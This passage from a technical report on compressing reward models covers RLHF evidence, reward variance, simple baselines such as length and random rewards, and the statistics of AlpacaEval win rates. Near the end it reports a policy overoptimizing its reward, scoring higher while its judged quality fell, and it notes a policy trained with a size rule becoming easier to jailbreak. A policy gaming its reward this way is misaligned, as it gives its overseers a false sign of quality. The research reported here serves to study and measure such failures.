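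With only ten reward models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The amount of training data probably explains much of the correlation, because more data would improve both the hidden states and the final scores. The models' sizes differ by a factor of less than three. MRMBench measures what information the hidden state contains, whereas the policy learns from the score alone. A compressed model could keep the information in its hidden state and still lose some of it in the last layer.

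The studies differ in what they varied and over what range:

| Study | Difference between reward models | Optimizer | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 13 or 70 billion parameters, two datasets | PPO | Small overall, possibly larger in reasoning |
| Tao and Li | Labellers from 125 million to 8 billion parameters | DPO | Almost none |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 models of varied quality | PPO | Clear for very weak models, then almost none |
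| Liu, Yi and colleagues | Four models of about 7 billion parameters, accuracy 46% to 78% | PPO | Clear up to the top two |
| Huo and colleagues | 3 or 8 billion parameters, five amounts of data | PPO | Strong correlation |

Most of these results can be reconciled if improving the reward model helps up to a certain quality and adds little after that. The weakest model that Liu, Yi and colleagues compared was wrong more often than right, and replacing such a model naturally helps. Malik and colleagues found that above some level, other factors determine the result.

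The skills on which a reward model becomes more accurate also matter. The mix data raised the small Tülu reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, and its accuracy on safety from 52.2% to 85.9%. But the policy already had a safety score of 91.8 before PPO, so it had little room to improve there. A more accurate reward model can only improve the policy on tasks where the policy still makes mistakes that the reward model can detect.

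The results from Huo and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile with such a plateau, because all ten of their reward models came from capable starting models. However, their experiment removes most other differences, since the reward models came from the same family as the policy and were trained on the same source of data. Small differences in quality may be visible under these conditions but disappear when the family, the data and $\beta$ all vary. This comparison is more relevant to a developer who compresses one reward model within its own family, and it is a reason not to assume that a loss of quality will have no effect. In the RM-Distiller experiments, the better student also gave a slightly better policy in every setting.

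Huo and colleagues also improved the policy without changing the reward model, by discarding answers during PPO whose hidden state was far from all the typical examples of the six qualities. They assumed the scores for these answers were unreliable. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%. Like confidence weighting, this limits the influence of scores that are probably wrong, and it might recover part of what a compressed model loses.

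### When the scores barely differ

A reward model's accuracy can also fail to predict how good the trained policy will be, because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own answers to a prompt. If these differences are tiny, the policy learns slowly, even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

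*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses this mathematically for a simplified policy. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt, and let $V$ be the average score of its answers, weighted by these probabilities. Without a KL penalty, training changes the probability at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(y)^2\,\big[r(y)-V\big] \;-\; \pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2\,\big[r(y')-V\big]$$

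Both terms depend on the scores only through their differences from the average score, $V$. If every answer scores close to $V$, the expression is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. The usual measure of these differences is the reward variance, the average of $[r(y)-V]^2$ over the policy's own answers.

Suppose a policy gives a good, a mediocre and a bad answer with equal probability. An accurate reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. A flawed one scores them 2, 0 and 1, so it ranks the bad answer above the mediocre one and gets one pair in three wrong. The good answer's score is 0.01 above the average with the accurate model and 1 above it with the flawed model, so the probability of the good answer rises 100 times faster at the start of training with the flawed model.

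Because of the KL penalty, the difference remains however long training lasts. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. With $\beta = 0.05$, the accurate reward model raises the probability of the good answer only from 33% to 40%, while the flawed one raises it to almost 100%.

If compression shrinks all margins by the same factor, rescaling the scores or lowering $\beta$ corrects this shrinkage. Many versions of PPO also rescale their learning signal in every batch. Ivison and colleagues used such a version, which may be why they found it robust to reward models with very different ranges of scores.

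Rescaling a whole batch does not help if the margins shrink unevenly. A compressed model might still separate correct from incorrect mathematics but give nearly the same score to every letter of advice. After rescaling, the mathematics prompts would dominate the batch, and the policy would learn little about advice. A test of pairwise accuracy would not detect this. The spread of scores over a whole dataset can also mislead, because it may come from differences between prompts, which give the policy no information about which answer to prefer.

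Training requires a spread of rewards that reflects real differences between the policy's answers. High variance alone does not show that a reward model is good, since random scores would also have high variance. Rounding noise from quantization also adds variance. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that clearly separates one policy's answers may give similar scores to another's. The variance usually falls as training makes the policy more consistent.

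The problem mostly concerns reinforcement learning, because best-of-N selection and ordinary DPO depend only on the order of the scores. The success of a 125-million-parameter labeller in Tao and Li's experiments therefore does not show that the same model would work in PPO.

A developer can check for this before training any policy. For example, the developer can sample 16 answers to each of 300 prompts from the starting policy and score all 4,800 answers with both reward models. For each prompt, the developer then divides the standard deviation of the compressed model's scores by that of the original's. If the ratio is about the same for all prompts, multiplying the compressed model's scores by a constant corrects the difference in scale. If the ratio is much lower for some kinds of prompt, the compressed model has lost the ability to tell answers to those prompts apart, and PPO will probably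 teach the policy little about them.

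## Comparing with rewards that have almost no parameters

A high retained gain does not prove that a compressed reward model kept what the original had learned. In the earlier example, the policy's win rate rose from 24% to 40% with the original reward model and to 38% with the compressed one, a retained gain of 87.5%. Suppose the developer also trains a policy with a one-line rule, such as a reward for longer answers, and that policy's win rate reaches 37%. The rule has a retained gain of 81%, although it contains nothing of the original model. Only three points of the original model's 16-point gain required a better reward than the rule, and the compressed model achieved one of those three.

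If the compressed model only ties with the rule, it may still hold far more information than the rule. Two rewards can raise the same score for different reasons, and the test can miss that difference. A developer who finds a tie needs a harder test before concluding anything about compression.

### A reward for length

Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of PPO's benefit comes from this. They trained Llama-7B on three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them with a prompt designed to make it worse.

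For each dataset, they trained one policy with a learned reward model and another with a reward that depends only on length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ is the only parameter. They set it to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. As another control, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI's models, then compared the results with the starting policy's answers on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the average length in tokens in brackets:

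| Dataset | Length at the start | Learned reward model | Length reward | Length reward, no KL penalty | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58 (230) | 56 (118) | 53 (167) | 48 (141) |
| Stack | 203 | 58 (257) | 59 (252) | 58 (248) | 57 (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63 (94) | 64 (98) | 51 (163) | 52 (117) |

An unchanged policy would win 50% of comparisons. The length reward therefore produced 75% of the learned reward model's gain on WebGPT (6 of 8 points) and slightly more than the full gain on Stack and RLCD. Sampling error is about two points for each win rate, so these data cannot establish which reward performed better on any of the datasets.

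A judge's preference for long answers would not fully explain these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won only about half the comparisons. Removing the KL penalty also made the answers longer and lowered the win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other easy ways to fill space, so the policy has to write more descriptive answers. If they are right, the length reward brought out an ability that the policy already had.

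The learned reward models were also weak, which made them easy to match. The one for WebGPT picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data by length, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. Among answers of similar length, 2% of PPO's increase in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. A strong current reward model would probably beat the length reward, and a current policy that already writes long answers would have less to gain from the length reward.

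### Preferring the larger model's answer

For DPO, a rule can label preference pairs without using the text of the answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated two answers to each of about 265,000 prompts, one with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Training Tulu 3 8B SFT on these pairs raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the official Tulu 3 preference data, which has answers from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

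In that comparison, both the answers and the labels differ. To isolate the effect of the labels, Geng and colleagues kept the pairs from the two small models and had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and the policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9. This policy did better than the one trained on the size rule's labels on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and worse on the mathematics test MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

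The two policies differed most notably on AlpacaEval 2. The one trained with the size rule reached 36.1%, up from 12.2% before training, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse. Geng and colleagues attribute this to length. Language model judges tend to favour longer answers, so GPT-4o's labels probably trained the policy to write longer answers. Its answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were about 200 characters longer on average, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rate for length. The size rule did not favour longer answers, because the larger model's answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777). The explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the gap should shrink or reverse in the uncorrected win rates.

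The direction of the labels matters. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, its average over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2. The effect was larger in a toy experiment, which showed that DPO can push a simple feature far beyond anything in the training data. They took a model that normally wrote about 6 bold headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per answer. With the labels reversed it wrote 1, and with three headings in both answers it still wrote 6.

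The size rule is less simple than it looks, because most of the information is in the answers, not the labels. Two language models with a combined 4.5 billion parameters wrote those answers, and the rule only had to pick the better model. Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The trained policy generally improved as the average quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. When the gap is large enough, a more careful labeller may add little.

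Training with the rule can also make a policy less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The policy's average score for resisting them fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the official Tulu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned this weakness from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a similar experiment with two Llama models, the larger one resisted jailbreaks better than the smaller one, but the policy's score still fell, to 82.0. The 11 benchmarks include no jailbreak test, so their average doesn't reflect this drop.

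A developer can use the size rule only on pairs built to differ in quality. The developer must know which model wrote each answer, and the rule cannot rank two answers by the same model. PPO and best-of-N selection both compare answers from a single policy, so the rule would give all of them the same score. A compressed reward model that does no better than the rule as a labeller for DPO may therefore still be useful in PPO or best-of-N selection.

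### Random and wrong rewards

Even a reward with no information about the answer can improve a benchmark score. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem and no reward model is needed. They replaced the program with worse and worse substitutes and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% at the start:

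| An answer earns a point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 answers by the untrained model | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward produced a gain 74% as large as correct rewards did. Rewarding wrong answers also improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with the random, wrong and format-only rewards, and the OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

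Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the Qwen mathematics models' tendency to write Python code in their answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although nothing executed it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

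Random rewards can reinforce a model's habits because of clipping, the mechanism in PPO and GRPO that keeps each update small. Without clipping, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it cancel on average. With clipping, once the probability has fallen more than, say, 20% below its old value, the algorithm blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Once it has risen more than 20%, the algorithm does the reverse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its lower limit is 0.68, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. For a likely token like this one, clipping can therefore block decreases but never increases, so training strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a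 reliable improvement.

Wu and colleagues argue that some of the solutions the model was likely to write were memorized. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, both scored zero. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random ones gave at most small and unstable gains, and inverted ones ruined the model. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

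The new arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in the model's confidence as well as in their novelty. Wu and colleagues note that the model typically gave its tokens a probability of about 0.5 on the longer problems, so it had no strong tendency for clipping to reinforce. Random rewards could therefore have failed on these problems even if memorization played no part in the MATH-500 results.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the view that these rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers. But Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, conclude that random rewards can also help when the model has not seen the test. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model gained from such rewards on two kinds of logic puzzle, which suggests that the match between model and task matters more than the model family. *Probe with Participation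 Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to successive checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, using synthetic mathematics problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, while some runs from later checkpoints reached high accuracy with random ones. These findings all fit the idea that a random reward can bring out only an ability the model already has, whether memory or skill.

A partly wrong reward can look almost perfect under the same conditions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Starting from the reported accuracy of 4.8%, it kept 95% of the accuracy gain it made with error-free rewards. The low starting accuracy was probably due to a formatting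 problem, since Shao and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 41.6%. Starting from that level, it would have kept 89% of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. A developer who tested a compressed reward model only on Qwen and MATH-500 could easily conclude that its errors do not matter.

### Preference pairs cut short

Instead of simplifying the reward, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, removed part of each answer. They took about 80,000 preference pairs, kept only the beginning of both answers in each pair, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The table gives its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gain relative to training on full answers:

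| Share of each answer kept | Win rate (%) | Gain relative to full answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.45 | 0 |
| 100% | 24.90 | 100 |
| 50% | 25.19 | 108 |
| 40% | 24.85 | 99 |
| 33% | 23.51 | 60 |
| 25% | 21.13 | −9 |

Removing text made almost no difference until about a third remained. The full answers improved the policy by only 3.45 points, so a one-point error in a win rate would shift these percentages by 29 points.

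Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on shortened answers, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. With 40% of each answer, the RewardBench score was 76.4, slightly higher than the 75.9 with full answers. But accuracy on ordinary chat, the area closest to AlpacaEval, fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. The overall score doesn't show this drop, partly because accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%.

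Using half an answer is a much weaker control than a length reward or a coin flip, because half an answer still contains a lot of information and the labels came from judgements of whole answers. It does show that the beginning of an answer often reveals which one people will prefer. Qi and colleagues see this as a warning. They call training on shortened answers "shallow alignment", which improves the metrics but may move the model further from what people value.

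### Simple preferences or undemanding tests

One explanation for these results is that the useful part of human preference is simple, so a small reward model could hold all of it and extreme compression should work. Another is that the tests mostly give credit for simple features and abilities that the policy already had. In that case, a compressed reward model could lose much of what the original had learned without lowering the policy's test score.

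The size rule is the best evidence that useful preferences are simple. It improved the policy in knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness, and reversed labels did not work in the smaller Llama experiment. The coin flip contains no preferences, so it is the best evidence that the tests are undemanding. The length reward fits both explanations, because people may really want fuller answers, or the simulated annotators may have been lenient.

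Wu and colleagues similarly had to distinguish memory from mathematical skill, and did so with problems that the model could not have memorized. The equivalent for preferences is a test on which the simple rule does not help.

A developer can run such a test on the reward model before training any policy, by looking only at pairs where the rule is wrong. In Geng and colleagues' data, GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's answer in 19.5% of pairs, or about 52,000. Suppose a compressed copy of the labeller agrees with GPT-4o on 85% of all pairs, compared with 80.5% for the size rule. If it agrees on 95% of the pairs where the rule is right, it agrees on only 44% of the others, which is worse than guessing. The distilled student in the RM-Distiller experiments had a similar weakness. It did well on RewardBench but favoured the worse answer in most of RM-Bench's hard pairs.

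The more expensive test is to train policies with the original reward model, the compressed one and the rule, then compare them in cases where the rule has no advantage. For a length reward, people could compare answers of equal length. For the size rule, the developer could use jailbreaks and other prompts on which the larger model does no better. They should also include problems that the starting policy usually fails to solve even with many attempts, and use policies from at least two model families.

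If the rule still matches the original on these tests, the useful preferences are simple, at least for those prompts, and the developer may not need a reward model at all. If the original does better than the rule, the compressed model's position between them shows how much of that advantage it kept. A compressed model that matches the original on AlpacaEval but does no better than the rule on the harder tests has lost information that AlpacaEval did not measure.

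The controls need no reward model training, but each one requires training new policies. In the 81-run experiment described earlier, adding a length reward with the same three values of $\beta$ and three random seeds would add nine runs.

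## What an AlpacaEval score can and cannot show

Several of the studies above use AlpacaEval scores to evaluate trained policies, and a developer who compresses a reward model will probably do the same because the test is cheap. According to the AlpacaEval project, one evaluation costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. Scoring all 81 policies from the ideal experiment would cost less than $810, which is trivial compared with the cost of eight months of training. But the losses that matter for compression are often smaller than the score's margin of error, and the score measures only part of what people want from a chat model.

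### From 805 prompts to a win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the current version, AlpacaEval 2, works. Its 805 prompts represent the requests people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. Most are short. According to EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, they average 165 characters, and the longest has 1,917.

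The policy answers each of the 805 prompts once. The benchmark pairs each answer with a stored one from a fixed baseline model, gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The same model also acts as the judge. It receives the prompt and both answers, in random order so that neither benefits from coming first, and picks the better one. The benchmark scores each comparison by the probability the judge assigns to the policy's answer being better, so a probability of 70% counts as 0.7 of a win. The raw win rate is the average of these scores, and the baseline would score exactly 50% against itself.

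To check judges of this kind, the AlpacaEval developers collected four human judgements on each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4-based judges agreed with the human majority on 65% to 69% of pairs, depending on model version and judging prompt. A single person agreed with the majority of the other three on 65.7% of pairs, and always picking the longer answer agreed with the human majority on 62.2%.

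The length rule was much worse at ranking whole models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human one, compared with 0.97 for the original GPT-4 judge, though the comparison covered only nine models. Averaging over many prompts cancels random errors, so a win rate can be reliable even when single verdicts are not. But it does not cancel errors in the same direction, such as those caused by a preference for long answers.

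### Correcting for answer length

Dubois and colleagues measured this preference by asking models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives the win rates in per cent, before and after their correction for length:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: normal | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: normal | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
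| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

One extra sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by up to 27 points, far more than most differences between reward models. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt $x$:

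$$P(\text{policy wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, $m$ is the evaluated policy, $b$ is the baseline, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ are their answers. The regression has three terms:

- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the policy's general strength relative to the baseline.
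- The middle term is the effect of length. The difference in length is divided by its standard deviation $s$, and the tanh function flattens the effect for very large differences. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this policy.
- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much the policy's chances depend on it.

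The length-controlled win rate leaves out the middle term:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the policy's strength is −0.6, $\phi$ is 0.8, the prompt term is zero, and the policy's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.6. This cancels the −0.6 and gives the policy an even chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%.

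Dubois and colleagues estimated the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. For each new policy, the benchmark fits only the other three quantities, so adding a model does not change earlier scores. They also added a weak penalty on $\phi$, because someone could otherwise raise a model's corrected score by cutting all its poor answers to a few characters, which would make the regression attribute the losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7%, and a corrected win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

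The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the score can rank models of very different quality. But the 38 models compared ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4 Turbo, so the correlation is weak evidence that the score can rank two policies that are two points apart.

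The correction also leaves some of the length effect in place. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its corrected win rate by 5 points, nearly a third of the 16-point gain in the earlier example, although some of the added detail may have been useful. The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing prompts where the policy's answer was relatively long with prompts where it was relatively short. If training makes every answer longer by about the same amount, the regression cannot separate length from general strength, and the penalty on $\phi$ favours attributing the effect to strength. A developer should therefore report the average answer length next to both win rates.

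### Replacing the judge

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of withdrawn models, gives 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-1106-preview. It also gave 23 October 2026, but a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) reported that the model was already gone. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included any version of GPT-4 Turbo. Developers can therefore no longer run AlpacaEval 2 in its original form through the standard API. The baseline's stored answers remain usable, but the judge needs a replacement.

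Many researchers had already switched to GPT-4o, as in the RM-Distiller experiments. That is a short-term solution because OpenAI plans to shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027. Researchers could keep using a judge with downloadable weights. In the AlpacaEval developers' tests, one based on Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority on 67.5% of pairs, about as often as the GPT-4 judges. But when one answer was clearly longer, it chose the longer one 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the original GPT-4 judge.

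Changing the judge changes the size of the gains. Dubois and colleagues had three judges evaluate the same models against the same baseline, with these length-controlled win rates in per cent:

| Judge | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.3 | 30.2 | 32.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.7 | 20.5 | 28.2 | 43.3 |
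| Mistral Large | 28.9 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 47.5 |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, but the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 10.9 points with one judge and 3.8 with another. Mistral Large also got its highest score when it was the judge. Retained gain is a ratio of such gaps, so it is meaningful only if the same judge scores the starting policy and both trained policies. If the starting score came from an old leaderboard and the others from a new judge, the ratio could take almost any value. The prompt difficulties in the regression also come from the old judge's preferences, so a developer who changes the judge should re-estimate them.

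### The smallest difference the test can detect

If every prompt is either a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 1.8 percentage points for a 50% win rate on 805 prompts. Consistent with this formula, the AlpacaEval project reports standard errors of 1.6 to 1.7 points for models with win rates between 41% and 72% on the first version of the test. AlpacaEval 2's fractional preferences can make the error of the raw win rate somewhat smaller. For the length-controlled win rate, a developer can estimate the error by refitting the regression on many random samples of the prompts, drawn with replacement.

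Two policies answer the same prompts, so part of their error is shared and cancels when one subtracts their win rates. If both have a standard error of $SE$ and their results on individual prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = SE\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the square root equals 1 and the 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. The interval would be ±4.9 points with no correlation and ±2.2 with a correlation of 0.8. Policies that started from the same model and trained on similar rewards may well be highly correlated. A developer can calculate the correlation from the judge's preferences on each prompt, so these are worth saving along with the final score.

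In the earlier example, the win rate rose from 24% to 40% with the original reward model and to 38% with the compressed one. The first gain is realistic, since *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.0% to 40.2%. With an interval of ±3.5 points, the compressed model's 14-point gain could be from 10.5 to 17.5 points. If the original model's 16-point gain is exact, the compressed model retained between 66% and 109% of it. Allowing for error in the 16 points hardly changes this range, because both gains use the same starting score.

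Many published improvements are smaller than 3.5 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested their modified form of DPO on four combinations of policy and training data. It beat the best competing method by 1.0 to 3.1 points each time, though their main table gives no standard errors. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than the single result a developer gets from comparing one compressed reward model with one original.

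These intervals cover only the choice of prompts, not the variation between training runs. If win rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when only the random seed changes, the interval for a difference between two single runs grows from ±3.5 to ±5.4. More prompts would not reduce the error from the seed, so the developer also has to repeat the training with different seeds.

### Setting a tolerated loss in advance

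The 2-point difference between the two trained policies is not statistically significant, since its interval runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5. This does not show that compression did no harm, because the data are also compatible with the loss of a third of the original gain.

Treating "no significant difference" as success also rewards poor experiments, because a test with fewer prompts can miss a larger loss. With only 200 prompts, the interval would be ±6.9 points, so a developer could lose 6.5 of the 16 points without finding a significant difference.

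A better approach is to decide before training how large a loss is acceptable, and to accept the compressed model only if the data rule out a larger loss. If the developer wants to keep at least 80% of the gain, the largest acceptable loss is 3.2 points. With a standard error of 1.76 points, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 2.9 points above the observed loss, so the compressed model passes only if its observed loss is below 0.3 points. The observed loss of 2 points gives an upper limit of 4.9 points, so the model fails.

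Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also requires the data to rule out a large improvement. Non-inferiority is usually enough for compression, because it is not a problem if the smaller reward model produces a better policy.

With the standard 805 prompts, the test is too strict to be useful. Even a compressed model that causes no loss would fail 43% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 1,500 prompts. If the true loss were 2 points, which is within the tolerated limit, the developer would need almost 11,000 for the same chance. Adding prompts of the same kind takes few resources compared with training.

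The calculation so far treats the 16-point gain as exact. To avoid this, the developer can combine the three preferences on each prompt into one number:

$$d_i = c_i - 0.8\,o_i - 0.2\,s_i$$

where $c_i$, $o_i$ and $s_i$ are the judge's preferences for the answers of the compressed model's policy, the original model's policy and the starting policy. The average of $d_i$ is above zero exactly when the retained gain is above 80%, as long as the original reward model improved the policy. In the example it is 38 − 32 − 4.8, or 1.2 points. With the same correlations as before, its standard error is about 1.6 points, so the data do not show that the compressed model kept 80% of the gain. The same method works for length-controlled win rates if the developer resamples the prompts as described above.

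The limit has to be strict enough that the best simple control fails it. In the earlier example, the reward for length kept 81% of the gain, so it would meet a limit of 80%. A stricter limit usually requires more prompts.

### What the score can reveal

Despite this coarse resolution, AlpacaEval can expose large failures, including some that don't show up in the reward model's scores. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter policy, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO and their own algorithm, DPPO, which limits each update by how far it shifts the policy's probabilities instead of by the ratio between new and old probabilities.

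With DPPO, the average reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one at step 150. This is overoptimization, because the policy had learned to increase its reward in ways that did not improve the judge's ratings. A developer who chose a checkpoint by reward alone would have kept the worse policy. Qi, Zhou and colleagues do not report the later AlpacaEval scores, so the size of the decline is unknown.

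The results for the policies they did report are, with length in characters:

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.39 | 69.38 | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.05 | 72.20 | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.90 | 79.93 | 2,003 |

The DPPO checkpoint's AlpacaEval score of 80.90% is probably somewhat too high, because the checkpoint was chosen by that score. Some checkpoints do well on a particular set of prompts by luck, and choosing the highest scorer favours them. A developer can avoid this by choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

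AlpacaEval can also detect the effect of a different reward model. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on two sets of preference pairs. They ranked one set with ArmoRM, a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters. The length-controlled win rate was 51.9% with that set and 40.2% with the other, a difference far outside the margin of error.

That improvement barely carried over to Arena-Hard, an automatic test with more difficult prompts. The policy's raw win rate rose from 31.2% to 33.9%, but its style-corrected win rate fell from 31.9% to 26.1%. So the ArmoRM pairs made the policy much better at what AlpacaEval measures, but not clearly better in general. A developer who compressed ArmoRM and looked only at AlpacaEval might preserve the 12-point gain without learning whether it reflected a broader improvement.

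### Room for improvement

Before any training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy already had a length-controlled win rate of 59.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, as scored by the judge. AlpacaEval was designed for much weaker models. A policy that starts this high has less room to improve, and it is unclear what further gains from a reward model the test could detect.

The starting win rates here left room for gains of 18 and 22 points, but equal improvements produce smaller gains as the win rate approaches 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement that raises a policy's win rate from 24% to 40% would raise a 59% win rate to about 76%, but an 81% win rate to only 90%. Two reward models that differ in quality could therefore look nearly the same when used to train a strong policy.

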